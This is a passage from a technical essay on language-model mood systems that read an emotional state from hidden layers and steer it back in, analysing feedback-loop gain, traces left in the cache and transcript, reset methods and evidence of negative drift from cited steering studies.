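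Writing a mood into the model may also change how it interprets the conversation. Reichman and colleagues trained small modules to shift the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen emotion while it classified English texts. On average, the share of texts it labelled with that emotion rose from 9% to 83%. The researchers trained the modules for this purpose, so an ordinary steering vector would probably have a weaker effect. Still, a negative mood might lead the model to interpret a neutral message as negative. Subtracting the known vector from the reading would not correct that error.

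### How a mood is read as one emotion and written as another

Kuli's study is the clearest evidence that accurate reading doesn't guarantee accurate writing. Kuli found the writing directions by running recordings of ten speakers through Moshi as if the model were producing them, then averaging the difference in internal states between each emotion and neutral speech. At layer 24, probes on the same kind of internal states correctly classified speech from unseen speakers as angry, happy or surprised 68% of the time, where chance is 33%.

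The writing directions for these three emotions were much harder to tell apart, and only sad was clearly distinct. Kuli built each direction twice, using different speakers. The two angry directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between angry and surprised. The two happy directions had a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happy and surprised.

Kuli then had Moshi speak 720 emotionally neutral sentences while adding each direction in turn, so that only the delivery could change. An automatic classifier gave the "angry" speech an average score of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. The "surprised" speech scored 0.46 for happy and 0.14 for surprised. Steering towards sad worked, and that speech scored 0.65 for sad. The pattern was similar when Moshi chose its own words, and random directions of the same size had little effect on the scores.

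Moshi's audio output explains part of the weak anger. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through it, they kept only 40% of their angry score. But the neutral score rose more than any other, so the audio output probably doesn't explain why the steered speech scored as happy. Removing half of the component that the directions shared raised the steered speech's angry score from 0.18 to 0.29 and cut its happy score from 0.33 to 0.16. Removing all of it left almost no anger, and surprise did not recover at any setting. The study used no human listeners and covered only one speech model, so the same emotions might not merge in text.

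Reading and writing can diverge because they use different information. A probe can rely on a small difference between two emotions if it is consistent. Steering has to move the model along a direction that changes its behaviour, and a difference between averages may consist mostly of what several emotions have in common. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by varying the direction gradually between the two uses:

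w ∝ (Σ + λ′I)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages of two groups of texts, Σ describes how much texts within a group vary, and I is the identity matrix. The setting λ′ is unrelated to the update rate. When λ′ is large, w is close to Δμ. When λ′ is smaller, w gives less weight to directions in which texts within a group vary widely.

The researchers compared steering directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all three language models they tested, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probe was. The best probe had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect for truthfulness, but it steered about as well for sentiment. The sentiment result is encouraging for a mood that stores only valence, but Kuli's results are a reason for caution if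 the mood stores separate emotions.

In a loop, this mismatch could have two effects. Suppose a user insults a voice assistant and the decoder correctly records anger. The encoder adds the angry direction, but the next reply sounds happy. If the decoder reads the delivery, the stored mood may switch from anger to happiness even though the user's behaviour hasn't changed. If it mostly reads the added vector, it may keep reporting anger while the assistant sounds cheerful, and the designer would see nothing wrong in the logs.

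### Where to place the decoder

Reading below the injection layer, much as Reda and El-Metwally's block reads before it writes, prevents direct self-reading. This holds even with a cache, because the cached keys and values at those layers don't contain the added vector either. But if the encoder writes early, the reading is poorer. Lilly, Mulligan's project, writes at layers 14 to 18 of Qwen3-8B. In the same model, *Emotion2Skill* found 16% accuracy at layer 16 and 37% at layer 24. Early layers also miss context. Sofroniew and colleagues found that phrases such as "not feeling happy" still activated the positive emotion at the emotion word in early layers, and that later layers corrected this. Moving the encoder to a later layer would allow a better reading but leave fewer layers for the mood to influence.

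Reading only the user's tokens keeps the assistant's latest reply out of the measurement. The mood vector must also be added only once the reply begins, or it will alter the activations at the user's tokens and the decoder will read it back directly. Even then, those tokens can attend to cached keys and values from earlier turns that the vector has already altered. A larger problem is that the decoder now measures mainly the user's emotion, so an angry user would give the assistant an angry mood even if the assistant's own reply was calm and concerned.

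A separate uninjected pass runs the finished turn through the model again without injecting the mood. The designer can then read the mood at any layer and from either speaker's tokens. The system has to process every turn twice and keep a second cache that has never contained the mood, since reusing the first would bring the mood back in. The second pass doesn't generate text, so it should take less time than writing the reply did. But it still processes the words the model wrote while the mood was injected, so a curt reply can lower the reading.

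## Amplification: when a written mood raises its own next reading

How strongly a written mood reinforces itself depends on the loop gain, g, which is how much one unit of injected mood changes the next reading. The gain was 0.5 in the train example, where the reading on a neutral question was half the written mood, and 0.6 in the self-reading example.

Those values and the gains and update rates in the calculations that follow are illustrative, but the algebra holds whatever the true values are. No published experiment appears to have measured g for a mood that a system reads from hidden layers and writes back into them.

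### The loop in one equation

In the simplest loop, the reading is the conversation signal s plus an echo of the current mood m:

r = s + g·m

The update rate λ then determines the new mood:

m(next) = m + λ(r − m)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

m(next) = [1 − λ(1 − g)]·m + λ·s

The expression in square brackets is the per-turn factor, the share of a mood that remains after a neutral turn. It is 1 − λ without feedback, and feedback adds λg.

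If s stays the same from turn to turn, setting m(next) equal to m gives a resting value of s/(1 − g) for the mood. Each turn multiplies the mood's distance from that value by the per-turn factor. When g is between 0 and 1, the factor is below 1 and the mood settles toward the resting value. When g equals 1, there is no resting value, and every turn permanently adds λs to the mood. When g is above 1, the factor is above 1 and the mood moves further from the resting value each turn.

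A lower update rate λ delays runaway but doesn't prevent it. The per-turn factor can also be written as 1 + λ(g − 1), which is above 1 for any positive λ when g exceeds 1.

The gain can also be negative. For example, a negative mood might make replies more apologetic, and the decoder might read the apologies as warmth. Mild negative feedback helps the mood recover. Very strong negative feedback makes it swing between pleasant and unpleasant in ever larger steps, but this would take a gain below about −5.7 with λ at 0.3.

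### The same loop at five gains

The table uses an update rate of 0.3. The third column shows a mood whose cause has gone, with every later turn neutral. The last three columns show a conversation that is neutral throughout and starts with a mood of 0, but every reading is 0.1 too low.

| Loop gain | Per-turn factor | Mood after its cause has gone | With the offset, after 6 turns | After 20 turns | Eventually |
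|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Halves in about 1.9 turns | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | Halves in about 4.3 turns | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | Halves in about 23 turns | −0.17 | −0.46 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Stays where it is | −0.18 | −0.60 | Keeps falling |
| 1.1 | 1.03 | Doubles in about 23 turns | −0.19 | −0.81 | Falls faster and faster |

The mood can drift even when the loop is stable. A stable loop with a gain of 0.9 multiplies the offset by ten, because 1/(1 − 0.9) is 10. A decoder that reads moods as too unpleasant by a twentieth of the scale's width therefore takes a neutral mood to the most unpleasant value on the scale, even though nothing unpleasant has happened.

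The loop multiplies real signals in the same way. A slightly tedious conversation, with a signal of −0.05, would eventually produce a mood of −0.5. The update rate doesn't appear in s/(1 − g), so changing it affects only how quickly the mood reaches its final value.

Feedback also weakens the protection that averaging gives against random errors. If the errors are independent from turn to turn and have a standard deviation of σ, they leave the mood with a standard deviation of

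λσ / √(1 − f²)

where f is the per-turn factor. With λ at 0.3, this is 0.42σ without feedback and 1.23σ at a gain of 0.9. In the second case, the stored mood is noisier than any single reading. It also changes slowly, so a run of bad luck in the decoder could look like a real low mood that lasts for dozens of turns.

After six turns, the loops with gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 0.03, although the first will settle and the last will run away. A six-turn test could easily miss the difference.

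Similar arithmetic applies to steering within a single pass through a model. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treated the layers as successive steps and tracked the gap between the model's average activations and the target activations. They proved that correcting this gap in proportion to its size, as common steering methods do, can keep it bounded but cannot close it under a constant disturbance. They observed this plateau in a randomly initialized 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their loop runs over layers rather than conversation turns, so it supports the reasoning about offsets but gives no value for g.

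### Where the gain comes from

An injected mood can reach the next reading through self-reading, through its effect on the reply, and through cached keys and values that the model computed while the vector was present.

Self-reading can be large even when the encoder and decoder both work as intended. Suppose the decoder reads neutral text as 0 and typical happy text as 1, and writing a mood of 1 moves activations the full distance from neutral to happy. At the layer where the vector enters, self-reading alone gives a gain of 1, and any additional influence through the reply makes the loop unstable. An encoder that faithfully recreates the state the decoder measured is therefore risky unless the designer keeps the added vector out of the reading.

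A weaker vector would lower the gain, but it might not affect the reply. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model performs tasks such as turning present-tense verbs into the past tense or translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen2.5-7B and 26 times as long in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors shrunk to the natural size had almost no effect.

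If mood vectors behaved the same way, an encoder strong enough to change the tone of a reply could produce readings far outside the normal range, and the gain could be well above 1. But these were task vectors, and the researchers had selected settings where steering worked strongly. A vector that steers well may also point in a different direction from the one the decoder measures, which would reduce self-reading. The comparison does show that the gain depends on the vector's size along the decoder's direction, relative to the difference between happy and sad text, so an injection strength such as "a tenth of the residual stream's length" is a poor guide to the gain.

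Shih and colleagues also added vectors at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases they tested, this removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. So the effect still depended on the vector itself through most of the layers. A designer might be able to remove much of the self-reading by subtracting the known vector before decoding, at least in the middle layers. But Shih and colleagues measured the model's answers, not a probe's readings, so this would need its own test.

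The best evidence of amplification concerns the effect of a model's earlier replies on its later ones. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B impossible number puzzles and told it after every attempt that it was wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. By the fifth turn, about 80% of replies scored 5 or more. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, the figure was about 14%.

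The placeholder hid the failed attempts as well as the frustrated wording, so the emotional part of the effect is probably smaller than the gap between 80% and 14% suggests. Rejection also raised frustration by itself, from an average of 1.7 to 3.4, when the model couldn't see its earlier replies. In another test, the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", and frustration stayed at about 1.7. A gain below 1 would produce this result, but the model was only mildly frustrated at the start, so the test doesn't show how quickly a strong mood would fade. Soligo and colleagues didn't inject a mood in any of these tests.

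There is less evidence on the cache. According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), ordinary activation steering can amplify across layers and tokens because it keeps intervening as the model generates text. The paper proposes changing the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, which should limit build-up within a reply. A mood system would still have to make a new change on every turn, and each change could depend on the effects of the one before, so the loop between turns would remain.

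For small moods, the three contributions should roughly sum to the total gain. Suppose self-reading contributes 0.6, the reply 0.2 and the cache 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Reading the mood in a separate uninjected pass would leave only the reply's 0.2. With an update rate of 0.3, the half-life of a mood would fall from 23 turns to about 2.5, and the loop would multiply an offset by 1.25 instead of 10.

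### Measuring the gain with one pulse

A researcher could also measure g by comparing two copies of a conversation that start with different moods. The researcher sets the stored mood of one copy to −0.5 once, leaves the other at 0, and watches the difference fade as both receive the same neutral messages.

Subtracting one mood from the other removes the conversation signal and any constant offset, because both copies share them. Dividing the difference on one turn by the difference on the turn before gives the per-turn factor f. The loop equation then gives the gain:

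g = 1 − (1 − f)/λ

If the update rate is 0.3 and the difference goes from −0.5 to −0.47 and then to −0.442, the per-turn factor is 0.94 and the gain is 0.8. After ten turns, the difference would still be about −0.27, compared with about −0.01 without feedback.

Models pick tokens partly at random, so the researcher would have to average over many pairs of conversations. A higher update rate λ would make the estimated gain more precise. An error of 0.01 in the per-turn factor changes that estimate by 0.1 when λ is 0.1, but by only 0.01 when λ is 1.

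Ordinary conversation logs would overstate the gain. A user who is angry on one turn is often angry on the next, so the mood would stay low even without feedback. Setting the mood artificially, as this experiment does, avoids this problem because the change doesn't depend on what the user says.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, show another difficulty with estimating a loop from logs. They measured how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1 during a conversation, then fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

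change in D = a + bD

Here D is the divergence, and 1 + b corresponds to the per-turn factor in the mood loop. Without reminders of the original goal, the slope b was −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers interpreted the negative slopes as a force that pulls the divergence back towards a stable level.

A simpler explanation for a slope near −1 is that D varies randomly around a fixed average, with no connection between turns. An unusually high value would then tend to precede a fall, and the slope would be −1. The 70B model's result is therefore weak evidence of a force that restores balance. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44, which would imply a per-turn factor of −1.44 and swings that grow every turn. Dongre and colleagues report that divergence stayed bounded, so the fitted line can't be taken literally. Their evidence against runaway is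 the measured divergence itself, which concerns departure from a goal, not mood.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* has the nearest comparison between a mood system with feedback and one without it. Its system wrote the mood into the prompt. In 25-turn conversations, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. One version used an update rate of 1, so its stored mood was the latest reading and its per-turn factor would equal g. Valence in that version fell during the hostile phase and became positive at about turn 14 in all five runs. In a version with no stored mood, valence stayed near zero throughout.

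Both versions received the same user messages and used the same word-based sentiment tool, so feedback may have caused the deeper fall. But the model sampled its replies differently in each run, and a summary measure of the mood's path still barely varied, if at all, which would be surprising if the replies had much influence on the readings. The study didn't estimate g, and it took its readings from words rather than hidden layers.

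Another version added strong momentum, which carries part of each change in mood over to the next turn, and it did not recover within the 25 turns. The update rule can explain this without feedback. At the momentum setting of 0.95, the mood's swings shrink by only about 2.5% per turn even when g is 0, a half-life of 27 turns. Slow recovery therefore indicates a high gain only after a researcher has accounted for the update rule.

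An experiment could separate self-reading from the effect of the reply by keeping the wording fixed. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) does this by having a model repeat a statement word for word. After each reply, the model receives a score for negative emotion and an instruction to raise or lower the next score. The experiment doesn't measure g, because the score returns as text with an instruction attached. But a researcher could have the model process the same reply twice, once with a written mood of 0 and once with −0.5. Any difference between the readings would then come from the injection, not the wording.

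### When one number is not enough

The loop equation assumes that doubling a mood doubles its echo, which may hold only over a narrow range. When Glover raised the strength of a stored echo to 0.20, the share of good choices jumped from 15% to 67%. If a mood's effect on replies had a similar threshold, the gain could be low for mild moods and above 1 for strong ones. A small pulse would then suggest that the loop was stable, even though one bad conversation could set off runaway growth. The pulse test would therefore need pulses of several sizes, both pleasant and unpleasant.

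Soligo and colleagues found a related difference between calm and highly frustrated starting points. They trained a version of Gemma to stay calm, and only 0.3% of its replies in their standard tests scored 5 or more for frustration. But when they made it continue an already extremely frustrated reply, 38% of the continuations did. None of the models they tested in this way recovered consistently. This happened within single replies and without a stored mood, but it suggests a gain measured near neutral may not apply at the extremes.

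Growth also has to stop at some point, at the latest when the mood reaches the end of its scale. Such limits can hold a mood at an extreme or give the loop two stable moods. A single value of g can't describe either outcome.

Earlier replies stay in the transcript, so a mood can also affect readings several turns later. Suppose one unit of mood raises the next reading by 0.6 and the reading after that by 0.5. Each effect is below 1, but they add up to 1.1, so the mood slowly grows. A researcher who measured only the next reading would wrongly conclude that the loop was stable. In a pulse test, a per-turn factor that changed from one turn to the next would be the warning sign.

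Storing several emotions creates a similar problem. Suppose a system stores fear and sadness, and each adds 0.7 times its current level to its own next reading and 0.4 times its current level to the other's. If the system stored only one of them, that emotion would fade. If both start at 0.2, each next reading is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22, and the two emotions grow together. A pulse test for such a system would have to push each emotion separately and track how all the readings changed.

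## Traces of the mood left in the text and the model's cache

A reset of the stored mood can leave behind the curt replies and the altered cache entries, and later turns draw on both.

### How the traces form

Suppose the assistant in the train example has 36 layers and the encoder adds the mood vector just after layer 20. As the model writes its answer, the vector shifts the probabilities for each next token, and the model picks a curt phrase over a friendlier one. That phrase joins the transcript, which the model can read on every later turn.

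The vector also changes the keys and values that the model caches for each token. Layers 1 to 20 compute theirs before the vector is added, so their entries depend only on the text. Layers 21 to 36 compute theirs from a residual stream that contains the vector, so even a word the model would have written anyway, such as "platform", gets different entries in those layers. When the user asks the next question, its tokens attend to these entries and can pick up some of the old mood. If that makes the next reply colder, some of the mood held in the cache is now in the text as well.

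Cache entries don't fade in storage. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) relies on this by rescaling cached values once, when the model first processes the prompt, and leaving them in place for the whole reply. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* changes the keys and values at a single token position, and in small models this was enough to produce more explicit step-by-step reasoning. In Llama 3.2 3B, it raised accuracy on science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%. The researchers tuned these edits for their effect, so an incidental trace of a mood may be weaker. The trace's influence may also shrink as attention spreads over a longer conversation.

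The mood probably leaves more of its trace in the cached values than in the keys, because *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that a refusal vector lost little of its effect when the attention scores stayed at their unsteered levels.

### A trace in the cache alone

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the trace left in the cache. They fixed the text of a first exchange and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B process it while they added a vector for one concept at layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then removed the vector and added a second user message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the vector, so any difference in the model's answer had to come from the cache.

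The answer depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could access its own earlier states, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without that text, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But with a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the injection raised it by 36 percentage points even without the text.

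The cache also preserved information about which concept the researchers had injected. The model had to choose from a numbered list of nine, which they reshuffled between trials. In the best prompt condition, predictions read from layer 62 were right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. The list included love and fear, which are close to what a mood system would write.

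*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that such results show that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognizes them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The limit matters little for feedback drift, because a persistent effect can change the next reading even if the model doesn't recognize it.

The signal was strongest around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last few layers. A decoder reading from around layers 58 to 62 might therefore pick up an old mood that hardly shows in the replies. The injection barely moved answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions about common misconceptions by up to 26 points. An old trace might likewise leave the train times correct but still affect a judgement the model was unsure about.

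The vector covered 22 layers at once, more than most mood designs would use, so a mild mood written at one layer might leave a much weaker trace. The researchers measured only the next turn, so their results don't show how quickly the trace weakens.

### A trace in the wording alone

Ordinary conversations show how much earlier replies can matter without any injection. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, ran three open models through conversations built from six question sets and recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, a false statement or flattery of the user's view. They then estimated how often the model stayed in the same state from one reply to the next:

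T = P(present next | present now) + P(absent next | absent now)

If the previous reply made no difference, T would be 1. The average was 1.31. On one set of harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal 67% of the time, which add up to a T of 1.57. Subtracting 1 from T gives the share of the difference that remains after each turn, much like the per-turn factor f in the mood loop. For these refusals the share was 0.57, which would leave less than a fifth of the difference after three turns. For false statements it was about 0.12.

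These figures probably overstate the effect of the wording. The researchers ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before, and a model that refuses one harmful request is likely to refuse a similar one even if it can't see its earlier reply. When they shuffled the questions, the carryover effect broke down. A change of topic may weaken the influence of earlier replies, or the similarity between questions may have produced much of the effect. Soligo and colleagues' placeholder test is closer to the mood case, because it kept the user's messages and hid only the model's replies.

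### Three kinds of reset

A developer who wants to clear a mood can do it at three depths, each including the one before.

| Reset | Vector on later turns | Altered cache entries | Cold wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mood variable to zero | Stops | Stay | Stays |
| Also rebuild the cache from the same text | Stops | Go | Stays |
| Also remove or replace the old replies | Stops | Go | Goes |

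Setting the variable to zero may appear to work at first. Suppose that the old wording and cache entries lower every later reading by 0.05, the loop gain is 0.8 and the update rate is 0.3. In the loop equation, the traces act like a conversation signal of −0.05. One turn after the reset, the mood is only −0.015, so a check at that point would miss the problem. After ten turns it is about −0.12, and it would approach −0.25 if the traces stayed constant. They would probably weaken as neutral replies accumulated, so the mood might never get that far.

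Processing the whole transcript again without the vector rebuilds the cache and removes the cached trace completely. A system that keeps a second cache for its decoder, built without the vector, could switch to that one instead.

Some systems discard the cache between messages and rebuild it when the user returns. If the encoder adds the current mood to every token during the rebuild, that mood affects the entire history, including turns from before it arose. If the mood is zero, the rebuild clears the old entries. Two systems with the same update rule could therefore drift differently if their servers handle the cache differently.

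Removing a reply from the text also requires rebuilding the cache from that point on. Later tokens attended to the reply, so their cache entries contain information from it. Dropping only the reply's entries would leave that information in place.

Removing text could make the assistant forget what it had said. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how this affects reply quality in real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. Another model compared replies written with the full history and with several shorter versions of it. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping it in full. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Replacing the assistant's replies with a placeholder reduced quality modestly, while deleting the whole history reduced it substantially.

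Full histories also carried mistakes forward. In one conversation, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. When the history included the model's old reply, the model copied a setting that belonged to the first method, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

Summaries therefore seem like an easy way to remove cold wording, although Huang and colleagues judged quality and relevance and didn't test whether a mood survives summarizing. The model being reset should write the summary with the vector off. Otherwise, the model might write that the assistant "reluctantly" gave the train times. The user's original complaint would remain, so the mood reading could still be negative for a legitimate reason.

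### Twenty turns of constant steering

Two experiments show what happens when steering continues for many turns. They test whether an injected concept persists, not whether a closed loop is stable, because neither used moods or wrote a stored reading back into the model.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran the longer of the two. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, tries to remove incidental features such as topic and style from a steering vector. It takes the average activation for the target concept, μ_t, subtracts the average over all concepts, μ_G, and keeps only part of the difference:

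v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

The projection P keeps directions in which activations spread widely for the target concept but not for the other concepts. The system then adds v at one layer, much as Glover's system adds an echo, but scales it to a fixed fraction of each token's activation length.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on five concepts: textures, pharmaceutical and regulatory terms, negative criticism of art, mathematics, and islands and other places. They ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method. After an ordinary first request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that referred to earlier replies. The system kept its cache throughout, so the altered entries accumulated. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on the concept and, separately, on fluency. A reply counted as successful if it scored at least 1 on both.

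The table gives the averages for the first three turns and the last three. Difference-of-means steering uses the plain difference between two averages, as Martorell and Bianchi's probes do. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales the activations instead of adding one vector.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
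| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive Covariance Steering kept the concept present, but the rise from 95% to 98% is weak evidence of growth. Each figure covers about 90 replies, so the difference is about three replies. The measure also can't show growth within a reply, because it counts a passing mention of the concept the same as a full discussion.

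With difference-of-means steering, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, but fluency collapsed because the model fell into repetition loops. If the vector had represented sadness, this result would have meant that the model got stuck repeating itself but showed no sign of becoming sadder.

In a closed loop, repetitive text could be hard to tell apart from mood lock-in. A decoder that read nearly the same sentence every turn would return nearly the same value, and the stored mood would settle there, so the log would look like lock-in. A test of the loop would therefore need to score fluency separately from mood.

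The vector's relative strength never changed, and unsteered replies stayed fluent, so the earlier steered turns probably contributed to the decline. The experiment can't show whether the damage came through the wording of those turns or through the cache. Rebuilding the cache without the vector partway through some conversations would help separate the two effects.

The system prompt failed differently: its replies stayed fluent, but the instruction lost influence. Steering every token doesn't always prevent this fading. *DIAL* (2026) applied a trained steering method to every token in a ten-turn conversation, and the concept score fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. A version trained with earlier, unrelated turns held up much better, which suggests that the original method worked less well in long contexts.

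The type of conversation may also explain part of the contrast. *DIAL* strung together ten separate requests, whereas Xenos and colleagues asked follow-up questions about replies that already contained the concept. Traces of the concept in those replies may have helped to sustain it. A mood might likewise last longer when the user keeps discussing the same subject.

Xenos and colleagues tested emotions in single replies but not in long conversations. In Qwen3-8B, their method scored 80 out of 100 for expressing the target emotion, compared with 62 for difference of means.

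### Steered values and an opposing user

A real user may push against the injected state. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, studied this with values instead of moods, using ten-turn conversations about dilemmas such as whether to leave a stable job for a freer one. They steered the assistant towards one value, such as security, while a second model played a user who pushed towards the same value or the opposite one, such as self-direction. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

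After each turn, the researchers ran a separate pass without injection and used a probe to compare the two values. For vector steering, the readings therefore mainly reflect traces the injection left in the wording.

A steered model's value reading often moved towards the user's value. When a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction and the user favoured security, the reading started at 2.10 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. With a fixed steering vector and an opposing user, the reading moved towards the user's value between the first and last turns in 8 of the 12 combinations of model, value pair and direction. With system prompts, it moved that way in 9 of 12, usually by more.

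The user's pull doesn't explain all of this movement, since Qwen's readings also changed by nearly a full point when nobody steered either side. The models' own preferences also mattered. All three tended to favour self-direction over security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power. When the two sides pulled in opposite directions, the average reading favoured the model's preferred value in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side was pushing for it. An injected mood might therefore leave a weaker trace in the text if it goes against the model's usual tone.

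When the assistant and the user both pushed against the model's preference, vector steering faded less than system prompts did, but some of that persistence may come from incoherent text. Liscio and colleagues scored coherence from 0 to 100 and counted repeated sentences, a measure they took from Herbster and colleagues' multi-turn test of compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). When a fixed vector and the user both pushed towards security, coherence was 25 in Qwen and 28.5 in the smaller Llama, compared with 83.5 and 92.9 without steering. The replies had fallen into loops, so the value may have appeared stable partly because the text had stopped changing.

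An adaptive version of the method weakened the vector when the activations already leaned towards the target, which delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Steering the same two models towards self-direction left coherence close to normal. A long test of a mood system with pleasant moods would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves with unpleasant ones.

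## Runaway negativity: whether and why the loop would drift downward

The loop equation is symmetric between pleasant and unpleasant moods. If the starting mood and every conversation signal change sign, every later mood also changes sign but keeps its size. Any tendency to drift downward must therefore come from outside the equation, either because the readings are negative on average or because unpleasant moods have a higher gain than pleasant ones.

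A bias in the readings can decide which way an unstable loop drifts. When the gain g is above 1, the resting value s/(1 − g) becomes a tipping point, so moods above it rise and moods below it fall. With a gain of 1.1 and a steady signal s of −0.05, the tipping point is 0.5, so a neutral mood falls, and so does a fairly good mood of 0.4. With a signal of +0.05, the tipping point is −0.5 and a neutral mood rises.

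A higher gain for negative moods than for positive ones can lower the mood even if the readings are unbiased. Suppose the gain is 0.9 for moods below zero and 0.5 for moods above it, with an update rate of 0.3. An insult takes the mood to −0.3 in one conversation, and a compliment takes it to 0.3 in another. After ten neutral turns, the mood is −0.22 in the first conversation and 0.06 in the second. A user who gave as many insults as compliments would therefore leave the system in a low mood.

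### Hostile users and repeated rejection

Angry users would lower the decoded mood if the decoder read their messages. If it read the assistant's turns instead, the effect would depend on how the model responds to anger.

Models differ greatly in how much frustration they express under pressure. Soligo and colleagues tested nine models from seven families, collecting 4,000 responses from each. In most conditions the user calmly said the answer was wrong, and in one the user was aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Gemma 3 27B's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 out of 10 between the first and eighth turns of the longest test. More than 70% of its conversations in that test reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Claude's most frustrated replies contained little more than an "ugh" or a few capital letters.

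These figures are a baseline for models without an injected mood. Distress can build up in some models from the conversation alone, so a mood loop added to Gemma would start with a model that already grows more distressed under repeated rejection. But the user kept supplying new rejections, so the rise alone doesn't show that distress causes further distress. The scale also didn't measure positive moods, so the test couldn't have detected a model becoming steadily happier.

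### A low resting state left by training

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how this changed emotional activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They applied the same emotion vectors to the model before and after post-training and compared activations at the colon before the reply. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally charged, such as extravagant praise or a question about the model being retired.

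After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "gloomy", "vulnerable" and "sad" were more active, and those such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards lower valence and arousal. They suggest that training may have moved the assistant away from gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

This is the most direct evidence for a negative lean, but it only shows a change from the earlier model and doesn't establish that the mood is below neutral. Warm vectors can also remain strong. When a lonely user told the model that it was the only one who really listened, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both before and after post-training.

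A designer could also remove most of the shift by using neutral conversations with the finished model to set the decoder's zero point. The changes on neutral and charged prompts were highly correlated (0.90), so one correction would largely cover both. The changes were somewhat larger on charged prompts, so a small negative shift would remain in difficult conversations. Setting the zero point on the model before post-training would leave the whole shift in every reading. Other decoder offsets could make readings either too positive or too negative.

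Soligo and colleagues found that post-training increased expressed frustration in Gemma but reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. They gave the original and post-trained versions of each model the same opening words of a reply and rated the continuations. The original versions expressed similar amounts of frustration. From a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the original Gemma and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. These are ratings of text, not hidden-layer readings, so they may not match the kind of shift that Sofroniew and colleagues measured.

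### Refusals and apologies that read as low mood

A negative mood might make the model refuse more often, and the decoder might then infer an even lower mood from the refusal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, provides evidence for the first step.

They started with a collection of 211,225 text samples labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they took a difference of means against the neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal from −1 to 1. They then looked for a valence direction w that would reproduce the ratings:

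w = Uβ, where β minimizes ‖Zβ − y‖² + κ‖β‖²

U contains the main directions in which the emotion vectors differ, Z gives each emotion's position along them, and y contains the valence ratings. The second term, scaled by κ, keeps the weights in β small. The researchers found an arousal direction in the same way and made it perpendicular to the valence direction.

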